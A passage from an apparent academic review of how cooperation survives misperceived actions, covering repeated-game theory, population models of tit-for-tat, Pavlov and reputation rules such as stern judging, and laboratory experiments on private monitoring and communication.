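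In the proposed equilibrium, normal people sometimes send the message after an alarming memory and never after a good one. Bad groups send it just often enough to leave the recipient undecided. This is not fully consistent, because someone with a good memory is more confident that the other group is normal. The message should therefore be worth more to them, and staying silent gains them nothing extra.

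Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that private messages prevent some conflicts from starting but do not shorten those that do start. A conflict between normal groups ends only when a young person mistakes an attack for peace, which takes 1/ε periods on average, where ε is the chance that a memory is wrong. If one memory in ten is wrong, the average is ten periods, and more accurate memories make conflicts last longer.

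They then suppose that messages sometimes leak, along with what happened next. The groups can stay at peace forever after a leaked success and fight forever after a leaked failure. Neither outcome depends on the doubtful part of the equilibrium. Bad groups always attack, so one publicly observed peace proves that both groups are normal. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is best for both.

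### Lost, late and misunderstood messages

Most of these results assume that messages arrive intact and that players speak at the same time. In the red and blue example, if B hears A's colour before announcing its own, B can defect in every round, repeat what A said and never face punishment.

Suppose the channel also garbles an announcement in one round in a hundred, and both players hear the same garbled version. Mismatches become about twice as common, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to about 1.70. If only A hears the garbled version, A hears a mismatch where B heard a match, and A cannot tell whether B is about to start punishing. The announcements have then become private signals themselves. Confirming each message does not necessarily help, as Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows.

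The players must also mean the same thing by their words. If A says "red" for what B calls "blue", two honest cooperators will contradict each other 99% of the time. Outside a model, categories can be less clear than colours. Herrera and Kydd's two states agree on what happened but not on whether it was a defection, so they could report everything they saw and still disagree about whom to punish.

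## Population models with errors of perception

Game theorists ask whether a player who understands the game would want to depart from a strategy, while researchers who model populations ask which strategies spread when people copy whoever earns the most, or when those who earn more have more offspring. These researchers call a rare alternative to the common strategy a "mutant". Players in such a model don't have to work out what a partner has seen.

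### Contrition when nobody feels guilty

Contrite tit-for-tat, whose users accept punishment after their own mistakes, does very well in populations where all errors are errors of implementation. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that started with only defectors, added random new strategies, and let one move in a thousand go wrong. Contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant took over in 79 of 100 runs when the gain from defecting was high and in 71 of 100 when it was low.

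Errors of perception bring back the feud. The table shows whom each player blames if both cooperate in round 1 but A wrongly sees B defect, and there are no other errors.

| Round | A does | B does | Who is guilty, according to A | Who is guilty, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | B | nobody |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |
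| 4 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |

Neither player ever thinks it is guilty, because each regards its own defections as justified punishment. This is true of any contrite player that carries out every move as intended, so such a player defects exactly when the last move it saw from the other player was a defection. If all errors are errors of perception, contrite tit-for-tat is therefore the same as ordinary tit-for-tat. Herrera and Kydd describe a similar deadlock between states, in which each side thinks the other owes it an apology.

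### Generosity and win-stay, lose-shift

Generous tit-for-tat can end this feud without anyone admitting guilt. If A and B each forgive a third of defections, A has a one-in-three chance of ignoring the false signal. If A retaliates instead, each retaliation has the same chance of being the last, so one false signal causes two defections on average.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repairs the error differently. A player cooperates if both players seemed to do the same thing in the last round, and defects if they seemed to do different things. After the false signal, A defects in round 2 while B cooperates. Both see that their actions differed, so both defect in round 3. Because their actions now match, both cooperate in round 4, although neither knows what went wrong.

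The table uses the payoffs of the running example. Its last three columns assume that one signal in ten is wrong.

| Strategy everyone uses | Cooperation if 1% of signals are wrong | Cooperation if 10% are wrong | Payoff to a user | Payoff to a lone player who always cooperates | Payoff to a lone player who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
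| Generous tit-for-tat | 98% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Generous tit-for-tat gives the most cooperation but is open to indirect invasion. Players who always cooperate earn slightly more than players who use it, because they never punish anyone by mistake. As they spread, fewer players punish defection, and defectors can then take over.

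In this model, a population playing win-stay, lose-shift resists a lone mutant who always cooperates, because its members exploit that mutant. It also resists a lone defector unless more than about 14.5% of signals are wrong, in which case the defector earns more than they do. The strategy has trouble getting started among defectors, since its users cooperate with a defector half the time.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, whose users return to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It also recovers from errors of perception and withstands larger gains from defecting because the punishment lasts longer.

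### Asking a third party

In *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, Boyd and Mathew (2021) bring back contrition by adding an arbitrator. In their model, a player sometimes fails to help but believes it helped, while its partner sees the failure. The partner can then ask a third party what happened. If the arbitrator finds that the player defected, that player is in bad standing; otherwise the accuser is. Whoever is in bad standing cooperates in the next round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again.

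This works even when the arbitrator is wrong, because both players accept the ruling and so agree about who should accept punishment. But complaining is only worthwhile if the rulings are accurate enough. In the running example, a player who says nothing gets 1 in the next round. A player who complains gets 1.36 if the arbitrator rules correctly and −0.36 if not. When errors are rare, complaining is worthwhile if the arbitrator is right more than 79% of the time. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the general threshold is b/(b + c).

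When errors are common, the main risk is that players will defect on purpose and blame it on error. Boyd and Mathew find that about 80% accuracy is enough to deter this for the payoffs they studied. If complaining lowers a player's payoff by half as much as helping does, the required accuracy rises to nearly 90%. They tested the strategy against many alternatives but could not rule out every possible invader.

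### Forcing a relationship between payoffs

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies. A player who uses one can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does:

αs_A + βs_B + γ = 0,

where s_A and s_B are the payoffs and A chooses the constants, within limits. If α is zero, A fixes B's payoff completely. Boerlijst and colleagues had already found strategies of this kind in the 1990s and called them equalizers. With an extortionate strategy, A instead takes the larger share of whatever the two earn above the payoff from mutual defection.

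Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived what remains possible when signals are private and noisy and players discount the future. In the running example, their condition for an equalizer reduces to

δ ≥ g / ((1 + g)(1 − 2ε)),

where δ is the discount factor, g the gain from defecting and ε the error rate. Noise also narrows the range of payoffs that A can impose on B.

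| Error rate | Lowest discount factor | Payoffs that A can impose on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

No equalizer exists at any discount factor when the error rate is above about 37%. The generous belief-free strategy with a retaliation intensity of 0.37 is an equalizer, so a partner gets 0.955 against it whatever the partner does.

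Extortion suffers more from noise. If signals are always correct, an extortionate player never cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so a partner who always defects gets nothing. If one signal in ten is wrong, some rounds of mutual defection look as if the partner cooperated, and the extortionate player sometimes responds by cooperating. That player can then demand a larger share only of what the players earn above a higher baseline. In the running example, A must set that baseline at 0.26 or more, instead of 0, to take two thirds of the surplus. A partner who always defects then gets about 0.11 while A loses about 0.03, so A can no longer be sure of earning at least as much as its partner.

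### Judging people by what they do to others

In larger groups, people often deal with strangers and rely on their reputations. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. In the standard model, two people meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a benefit b. Donors help recipients they think are good and refuse those they think are bad. Observers then decide whether the donor is good or bad.

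The table shows three rules that observers might use.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good person | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad person | good | bad | good |
| Refuses a bad person | bad | good | good |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on whether they help. Donors who refuse to help a bad person therefore become bad, others then refuse to help them, and bad reputations spread. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules without this flaw and found eight, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable if everyone agrees on each person's reputation. The eight include stern judging and the more tolerant simple standing.

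### How one misperception spreads

Suppose Ann and Ben both use stern judging and agree about everyone, until Carl helps someone and Ben mistakes this for a refusal. Ann still thinks Carl is good, but Ben now thinks he is bad. Dora then meets Carl. If she helps him, Ann thinks she is good and Ben thinks she is bad, and if she refuses, their judgments are reversed. Either way, Ann and Ben now disagree about Dora too, though both saw her action correctly.

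They may agree about Carl again once he helps someone they both think is good, but anyone who meets Dora in the meantime becomes another source of disagreement. On average, each disagreement leads to one other before it is resolved, and every new error adds one more. If both observers see every act but misjudge 1% of them, they disagree about roughly 16% of people after everyone has been a donor ten times, and about 43% after fifty times. Eventually they disagree about half of people, the same share as if both judged at random.

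In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved that this happens at any error rate above zero, and if some people miss some interactions. In one simulation, 100 people all started with good reputations, 99% of them observed each interaction, and they misjudged 1% of what they saw. After 5,000 interactions, opinions were completely disordered, and about half of all judgements were good. By contrast, if everyone sees everything and judges it correctly, nearly everyone has a good reputation.

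Reputation then no longer gives anyone a reason to help. An observer is equally likely to think well or badly of any recipient, so helping and refusing are equally likely to earn the donor a good reputation.

Simple standing limits the spread of disagreement because observers judge anyone who helps to be good, whoever the recipient was. If Dora helps Carl, Ann and Ben both think well of her, although they disagree about him. Their disagreement spreads to Dora only if she refuses. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* likewise finds it "crucial with private assessment" that observers approve of helping a bad person, a feature shared by only half of the leading eight.

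The difference appears in how often people cooperate when everyone follows the same rule and 2% of judgements are wrong. These figures follow from the model in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024).

| Rule | Everyone shares one opinion | Everyone sees each act and judges it separately | One person sees each act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |
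| Stern judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | about 96% | 88% |

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) studied whether the leading eight strategies would evolve under such conditions. Errors of perception made most of the eight unstable, and most did not evolve at all. Even when one did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. Josef Tkadlec, one of the researchers, explained in *Communication is key for cooperation in society, study finds* that under some strategies a single disagreement could split a population into two hostile camps. Under others the population could recover, but this might take a long time.

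### Why high cooperation can still be unstable

The 88% for simple standing assumes that everyone keeps following the rule. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent, as they are when only one person sees each act.

Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and has to decide whether to help him while Ben watches. Her reputation with Ben depends on what Ben thinks of Carl, which she can't infer from her own opinion. She therefore has no reason to treat Carl differently from anyone else. Under simple standing with a 2% error rate, she gets a good reputation 98% of the time if she helps and 14% of the time if she refuses. If the benefit of help is more than about 1.2 times its cost, Ann does best to help everyone, and otherwise to help no one. Matsushima's theorem uses the same reasoning, with a private signal in place of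 a private opinion.

A mixture of strategies may still support cooperation. Murase and Hilbe mention earlier models in which users of simple standing coexist with people who always help. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, users of simple standing instead coexist with a minority of defectors, and nobody always helps. A population of only defectors is also stable in that model, so cooperation depends on the initial mix of strategies.

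### Bringing opinions into line

If opinions are correlated, Ann can infer something about Ben's view of Carl from her own. Murase and Hilbe measure this with h, the probability that a randomly chosen person thinks well of another, and h_G, the probability that Ben thinks well of Carl given that Ann does. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h, and if everyone agrees, it equals 1. These probabilities, the rule and the error rate together determine whether people do best to help those they think good and refuse those they think bad.

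If everyone sees every act and errors are rare, simple standing is stable when the benefit of help is between about one and two times its cost. The upper limit exists because most of the people Ann thinks are bad are victims of an error, either hers or someone else's, and any other observer thinks well of about half of them. If she refuses to help someone she thinks is bad, she therefore has about a 50% chance of losing her good reputation with that observer. When the benefit is more than twice the cost, she does better by helping everyone. Stern judging is not stable at any benefit, because seeing the same events does not make observers agree under that rule.

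Gossip can rescue stern judging. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyse, people repeatedly adopt a random other person's opinion of someone. Gossip of duration τ reduces disagreement according to

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

The table shows what this means for stern judging at a 2% error rate. The first column compares the level of disagreement with the level expected if opinions were independent and the same overall share of them were good.

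| Disagreement removed by gossip | Cooperation | Benefit of help, relative to its cost, needed for stability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | never stable |
| 10% (τ = 0.1) | 55% | 5.6 |
| 26% (τ = 0.3) | 66% | 2.1 |
| 63% (τ = 1) | 94% | 1.1 |
| 95% (τ = 3) | 98% | 1.04 |

A little gossip can make the rule stable if help is very valuable, but people cooperate more than 90% of the time only if gossip removes more than half of the disagreement. Murase and Hilbe suggest that this may limit the size of cooperative groups, because opinions are harder to align in larger ones.

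### Averaging opinions into a reputation

In *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, Mun, Le and Baek (2024) let people combine their opinions instead of copying one person's. Opinions and help vary continuously from 0 to 1, and after each round of interactions, everyone adopts the group's average opinion of each person. Disagreements disappear over time even if people give their own opinions extra weight, provided they give some weight to others' opinions.

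Agreement alone does not save stern judging in this model. Suppose errors have lowered everyone's reputation from 1 to 0.99. People then help each other at a level of 0.99, and the rule assigns a new reputation of

1 − 2 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.99² = 0.98.

The next round lowers the reputation to 0.96, and it keeps falling towards one half. Under simple standing, the new reputation is 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² = 0.9901, so it slowly recovers. Mun and colleagues find that cooperation survives small errors under only four of the leading eight, those under which a good person can help a bad one and keep their good reputation.

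This seems to conflict with the finding that gossip restores cooperation under stern judging. The results differ because the gossip model treats a person as either good or bad, while averaging opinions allows degrees in between. Once everyone agrees that Carl is bad, refusing him is clearly right and does not hurt the donor's reputation. With averaged opinions, Carl can be slightly less than good, and donors lose a little reputation for giving him slightly less than full help.

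Averaging also weakens the rules that do work. People who judge others by a slightly different rule earn the same as everyone else, so these variants can spread by chance, and nothing in the model pushes the population back to the original rule.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) studies populations in which everyone agrees on reputations but information is sometimes missing. If people miss some acts and keep the old reputation in the meantime, the conditions for stable cooperation do not change, because each act is less likely to affect a reputation but the effect lasts correspondingly longer. If reputations instead sometimes become unknown to everyone, cooperation requires larger benefits. When people know a recipient's reputation only half the time, the benefit of help to the recipient must be at least twice the cost to the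 helper.

### Foresight and lying

People in these models follow fixed rules and do not reason about why others disagree with them. If Ben uses stern judging and sees ten people help Carl, whom he considers bad, he concludes that all ten are bad. A more thoughtful observer would suspect that he had misjudged Carl. People in the models also do not foresee that a justified refusal will look unjustified to others, so they do not explain it in advance. Murase and Hilbe consider only mutants who act differently, not those who judge others differently. They note that mutants whose judgements agree more closely might be able to invade.

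Lying is a more serious omission for the remedies that depend on sharing opinions. In both the gossip model and the averaging model, people share their true opinions. False judgements arise only from errors that occur at a fixed rate, whereas a liar would presumably lie more when there was more to gain. In work on communication in repeated games, by contrast, honesty has to be in each player's interest.

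*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misreport other players' reputations. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it and rely on their own experience. Lying could therefore undo the agreement that gossip creates, even if most players remained willing to cooperate.

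## Laboratory experiments with people

Experiments can show which rules people choose for themselves, whereas in population models the modeller decides which rules the players can follow. Usually, students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, on computers and with anonymous partners. After each round, the computer randomly continues or ends the game, so the chance of another round acts as the discount factor. When a game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again.

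### The same game under three kinds of monitoring

The running example takes its payoffs and error rate from an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, who recruited 206 people at New York University. Of these, 66 played with perfect monitoring, 68 with public monitoring and 72 with private monitoring. Each session had between 9 and 22 games, which lasted ten rounds on average and 37 at most.

Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups. People with perfect monitoring saw what their partner did, but the computer still varied their payoffs at random, as a false signal would have. The three groups also played games of the same lengths, because earlier experiments had found that a game's length affects how people play later games.

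The table shows results for the last four games of each session, from a 2015 draft of the study.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both partners do the same thing | 72% | 71% | 66% |

The theory doesn't predict a particular cooperation rate under private monitoring, because permanent defection and nearly full cooperation can both be equilibria. It does suggest that people should find cooperation harder than under perfect monitoring, but these participants did not find it harder.

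Private monitoring may well reduce cooperation compared with public monitoring, but the evidence is less clear. The 12-point gap between them is not statistically significant, although the equally large gap between public and perfect monitoring is. The tests allow for people in the same session influencing each other, and with only four sessions per group, a real difference could be hard to detect. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether public noise helps or hurts cooperation. Fudenberg and his colleagues found more cooperation with a little noise than with none, while Aoyagi and Fréchette had earlier found less.

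People might cooperate out of kindness even in a game with only one round, so Aoyagi and colleagues used earlier experiments to predict how often people would cooperate in a single round with these payoffs. First-round cooperation under private monitoring was 26% or 35% higher than predicted, depending on which earlier experiments they used.

Partners also matched, meaning they chose the same action, more often than the theory predicts. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players with these signals match in half of all rounds. After round 1, partners under private monitoring matched about 12 percentage points more often than if they had chosen independently. The draft describes the gap between public and private monitoring as significant in one passage and insignificant in another. Frequent matching does not show that people can start and end punishments together, because partners also match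 once one always defects and the other has given up on cooperating.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when people change partners every round. Monitoring is then private in another sense, because players see what their current partner does but not what happens in other pairs. In theory, a group can still cooperate if everyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, because one defection would then eventually end cooperation for everyone. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which people failed to keep cooperation going this way, even in groups of six. In later experiments, this worked only in very small groups.

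### How researchers estimate strategies

A player's choices do not directly reveal a strategy. Someone who has cooperated for five rounds and seen only good signals could be using any of the cooperative strategies. Most researchers therefore use a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. They list candidate strategies and assume that each person uses one of them throughout, apart from occasional mistakes. For each person, they count how many choices match each strategy. The probability of person i's choices is then

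Lᵢ = Σₖ φₖ β^(mᵢₖ) (1 − β)^(nᵢₖ),

where φₖ is the share of people who use strategy k, and β is the probability that someone carries out their strategy correctly. The number of i's choices that match strategy k is mᵢₖ, and the number that do not is nᵢₖ. A computer finds the shares and the value of β that make everyone's choices, taken together, as probable as possible.

Suppose nine of a player's ten choices match tit-for-tat and seven match grim trigger. If β is 0.85, the choices are about 32 times as probable under tit-for-tat. We can learn little about the population from one such player, but the estimates become more precise with more players and games.

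Aoyagi and colleagues used a list of 15 strategies. The table shows their estimates for the main ones.

| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Lenient grim trigger | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Lenient versions of tit-for-tat | 26% | 35% | 12% |
| Running score | 0% | 11% | 20% |
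| *All lenient strategies* | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| *All forgiving strategies* | 46% | 53% | 45% |

The running score, called "Sum2", starts at zero. It goes up by one after a good signal and down by one after a bad signal, but never above 2 or below −2. The player cooperates unless the score is negative.

This rule can prevent the feud that a false signal starts between two tit-for-tat players. If A gets a false signal in round 1, A's score falls to −1 and B's rises to 1. In round 2, A defects and B cooperates. A then sees cooperation and B sees a defection, so both scores return to zero and both players cooperate in round 3. Once the scores reach 2, a single false signal has no effect.

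A partner can also exploit the rule. In the running example, a partner who defects in every third round would earn about 1.07 a round, compared with just under 1 for steady cooperation. So it is not an equilibrium for both players to use the running score, even though it was the most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring.

According to the draft, people with private signals were more lenient than those who saw every action, but less forgiving than those who shared the same signals. The evidence is stronger for the leniency result than for the forgiveness result. People who had cooperated and then got a bad signal cooperated again 41% of the time under perfect monitoring, 47% under private monitoring and 55% under public monitoring. The difference between perfect and private monitoring was statistically significant when people had cooperated consistently before the bad signal,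 but the difference in the estimated shares of lenient strategies, 33% against 51%, was not (p = 0.13).

People who had defected and then got a good signal cooperated again 47% of the time under public monitoring and 35% under private monitoring. This difference in forgiveness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and many of these people may have been permanent defectors who made a mistake. In the abstract of the published article, Aoyagi and colleagues kept the finding that strategies are more complex and more lenient under imperfect monitoring but dropped the comparison of forgiveness.

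### Retaliation when signals are noisier

In the belief-free equilibria described earlier, players must retaliate more strongly when signals are less accurate. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested this with 224 students in Tokyo. Half got signals that were correct 90% of the time, and the other half got signals that were correct 70% of the time. Each student played five games with a 29/30 chance of continuing after each round, so the games lasted about 30 rounds on average. The experimenters set the gain from defecting at only 0.22, on the scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1, so that cooperation was possible even with poor signals.

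The last two rows of the table follow from their figures if partners respond only to the latest signal.

| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Retaliation intensity | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Intensity needed for the equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| What a player gives up by cooperating | 0.22 | 0.22 |
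| What the player can expect in return | 0.35 | 0.14 |

People retaliated slightly less when signals were noisier, although the equilibrium requires them to retaliate twice as much. With accurate signals, they punished more than necessary, and cooperation was clearly worthwhile. With noisy signals, they punished so little that a partner could have earned more by always defecting, yet people still cooperated in about three in five choices. Calculating retaliation intensity for each person and then averaging gives lower figures, 0.30 and 0.25, but the same conclusion.

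Aoyagi and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The equilibrium requires an intensity of 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 under public and private monitoring. Their subjects' intensity was 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private. This ordering is not very robust, because in round 2 alone the intensity was lowest under perfect monitoring.

One explanation is that people respond to how likely their partner is to have cooperated, given the signal, as players do in a belief-based equilibrium. At the cooperation rates in Tokyo, when signals were 90% accurate, this probability was 98% after a good signal and 38% after a bad one, a difference of 60 percentage points. When signals were 70% accurate, the probabilities were 78% and 39%, a difference of 39 points. Someone who cooperates with people who seem to have cooperated would therefore react more strongly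 to the accurate signals. Aoyagi and colleagues likewise suggest that people have a stronger urge to react when their partner's intention is clearer.

People who reason this way punish least when deterrence requires the most punishment. If they had more time to learn that defection earns more, cooperation under noisy signals might decline. But Kayaba and colleagues found little or no change across the last three of the five games.

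### Waiting for a second bad signal, or punishing at random

Both teams found that people often let a bad signal pass, but explain this differently. Aoyagi and colleagues think many players look back over several rounds and punish only when bad signals accumulate. Kayaba and colleagues think more players respond only to the latest signal and punish a bad one only with some probability, as in generous tit-for-tat.

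The lists of candidate strategies account for part of the disagreement. Aoyagi and colleagues included no strategies that randomise. Kayaba and colleagues let the probability of cooperating after each kind of signal vary from 0 to 100% in steps of 12.5%. This gives 45 versions of generous tit-for-tat in which cooperation is at least as likely after a good signal as after a bad one.

Suppose a player gets ten bad signals, no two in a row, and cooperates after six of them and defects after four. Tit-for-two-tats prescribes cooperation each time, so the four defections would have to be mistakes. If people make mistakes 15% of the time, a strategy that defects with probability 40% after each bad signal makes these choices about six times as probable as tit-for-two-tats does. But if the list contains no random strategies, the method may classify the player as a user of tit-for-two-tats who makes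 many mistakes.

If the player instead always defected after two bad signals in a row, and never after just one, tit-for-two-tats would fit better. But when signals are 90% accurate and the partner cooperates, the chance of bad signals in two given consecutive rounds is only 1%. Many players' choices therefore provide little evidence about which strategy they use.

Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 60–80% of their subjects used some form of generous tit-for-tat. That estimate counts people who ignored signals altogether, for example by always cooperating.

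| Estimated share of subjects | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, including versions that ignore signals | 63% | 78% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, excluding those versions | 53% | 59% |
| Strategies that look back over several rounds | 38% | 21% |
| Generous tit-for-tat at about the equilibrium intensity | 13% | 5% |

The differences between the second and third rows are not statistically significant at the 5% level. At 90% accuracy, the most common single strategy, with a 16% share, is a hybrid whose users wait for two bad signals in a row and then punish half the time. So the estimates do not rule out a large role for memory. But fewer people seemed to look further back when signals were noisier, which contradicts the idea that people compensate for poor signals that way, as in Matsushima's long reviews.

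Kayaba and colleagues also used longer games and a smaller gain from defecting than Fudenberg and his colleagues did. Fudenberg's group had included a few versions of generous tit-for-tat on their own list of strategies and found few people using them, but their experiment had public monitoring. Kayaba and colleagues say they cannot identify which of these differences is responsible for the different results.

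Another difficulty with the usual form of generous tit-for-tat is that its users ignore their own last action. Under private monitoring in New York, people who got a good signal cooperated 92% of the time if they had just cooperated and 35% of the time if they had just defected. No single version of generous tit-for-tat produces this pattern, but a mix of people with different strategies could, if those who had just defected were mostly people who rarely cooperate.

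Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, included both kinds of strategy in their list. They estimate that among people with private signals who could not talk, 52% always defected, 21% used a form of grim trigger that waits for two bad signals before defecting, and 27% used a random strategy called "semi-grim". Semi-grim players cooperate after cooperating and getting a good signal, defect after defecting and getting a bad one, and otherwise cooperate 35% of the time. This result doesn't entirely fit either team's account.

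Asking people to write down their strategies could help identify which ones they use. When Dal Bó and Fréchette did this under perfect monitoring, the most popular strategies were the ones their statistical method had identified. But players with perfect monitoring have less reason to be lenient, so the result does not establish how people handle false signals.

The distinction matters to a partner who wants to cheat. If signals are accurate, the partner can defect every other round against tit-for-two-tats and rarely be punished, whereas every defection risks punishment from a player who punishes 40% of bad signals at random.

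### Talking before and during the game

Dvorak and Fehrler mainly tested whether talking helps people cooperate. They divided 458 people in Konstanz into nine groups, combining the three kinds of monitoring with three rules about talking. Three groups could not talk, three could chat freely for two minutes before each game, and the other three could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Everyone played seven games, in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. One signal in ten was wrong.

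Cooperation was riskier than in New York. On the usual scale, a player gained 1 instead of 0.36 by defecting against a cooperator, and lost 2 by cooperating with a defector. In the online appendix to the published article, Dvorak and Fehrler measure this risk by the minimum probability that a partner starts on grim trigger, rather than always defecting, at which a player does better by starting on grim trigger too. This probability was 40% under perfect monitoring, 76% under public monitoring and 77% under private monitoring. In the game that Aoyagi and colleagues used, it is only 13% under private monitoring.

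The table shows results for the last three games.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 without talk | 38% | 28% | 43% |
| Cooperation in round 1 with talk before the game | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Cooperation in round 1 with talk before every round | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds with talk before the game | 9 points | 36 points | 36 points |
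| Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds with talk before every round | none | 13 points | 12 points |

Dvorak and Fehrler found no difference in cooperation between the kinds of monitoring when participants could not talk, although the risk measure suggests that cooperation should have been easier with perfect monitoring. So the similar cooperation rates in the New York experiment were not just a result of the low-risk payoffs used there.

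A chat before the game raised average cooperation in the last three games by 66 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 44 under public monitoring and 54 under private monitoring. The increase under private monitoring is surprising because the known equilibria without further communication are so complicated that two people could hardly agree on one in two minutes. People seem to have agreed simply to cooperate.

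The players' agreement did not settle what to do after a bad signal. With perfect monitoring, players received no false signals about what their partners had done, and cooperation held up. With noisy signals, cooperation started almost as high and then declined. Talking before every round gave players a chance to clear up false signals before those signals led to repeated retaliation.

People with private signals responded to a bad signal in a way that fits this explanation. If they had cooperated in that round, they cooperated in the next one 43% of the time without talk, 59% with an initial chat and 73% with a chat before every round. If they had defected, they returned to cooperation 4% of the time without talk, 7% with an initial chat and 37% with a chat before every round. An initial chat therefore did much more to prevent punishments than to end them.

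Two research assistants classified the players' messages. Under private monitoring, many players truthfully told their partner which signals they had received. Dvorak and Fehrler had chosen payoffs that made honest reporting possible in equilibrium, but nobody told the players to report honestly or explained why they should.

Repeated talk raised average cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. Over all seven games, it significantly slowed the decline in cooperation under public and private monitoring, but the evidence for this is weaker in the last three games (p = 0.18 and p = 0.08). The extra benefit of repeated talk was significantly greater with noisy signals than with perfect monitoring only in the final game. In the published version, Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that one chat is enough under perfect monitoring, but that people need to keep talking when signals are noisy.

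### Using signals that match

Awaya and Krishna's theory requires players to notice whether their reports match, even if a single report gives them little information. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can do this. They made all signals public, as if everyone had reported them honestly, so they did not test whether people would lie.

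Each player's action produced a signal that was wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the two signals were always identical if both players had done the same thing, and independent otherwise. Two different signals therefore meant that one player had cooperated and the other had defected. In a second group, the signals were always independent. Players in both groups could chat for two minutes before each game, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another.

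Bao and colleagues chose the payoffs so that, in theory, only the group with correlated signals could sustain cooperation. With correlated signals, cooperating until the signals differ and then defecting forever is an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.54. With independent signals, grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 0.81, just above the 0.8 used in the experiment.

Contrary to the prediction, people cooperated in 78% of rounds with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. In the last three games, cooperation fell over the first five rounds by 19 percentage points with correlated signals and by 9 points with independent ones.

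People had noticed the correlation. An estimated 40% of the first group defected permanently once the signals differed, and another 16% defected for one round after each mismatch. In the second group, an estimated 76% always cooperated. When cooperators got a good signal about themselves and a bad one about their partner, they cooperated again 33% of the time in the first group and 79% in the second. The correlation helped people detect defection, but it also removed the doubt that made the second group lenient.

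People may also have used the correlation only partly. If a cooperator's own signal was bad and the partner's was good, the mismatch still proved that the partner had defected. Yet cooperators in the first group kept cooperating 83% of the time after this combination. The combination was rare, so the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that some people paid more attention to whether the signal about their partner looked good than to whether the two signals matched.

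The estimates again depend on which strategies are on the list. When Bao and colleagues added 14 more strategies, a lenient version of grim trigger became the most common in the first group, although the strategies based on matching signals kept significant shares.

It is still unclear why people with independent signals were so lenient. Bao and colleagues suggest that chatting made them care more about their partner. The discount factor was also very close to the level at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and few people would notice the difference between 0.80 and 0.81.

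These two groups belong to a larger project. The experiment's registry entry, *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2025), also lists groups with private monitoring and correlated signals, which are not in the 2024 paper. Among other questions, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler ask how far reporting signals can make up for the lack of a common record.

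### How far the results carry

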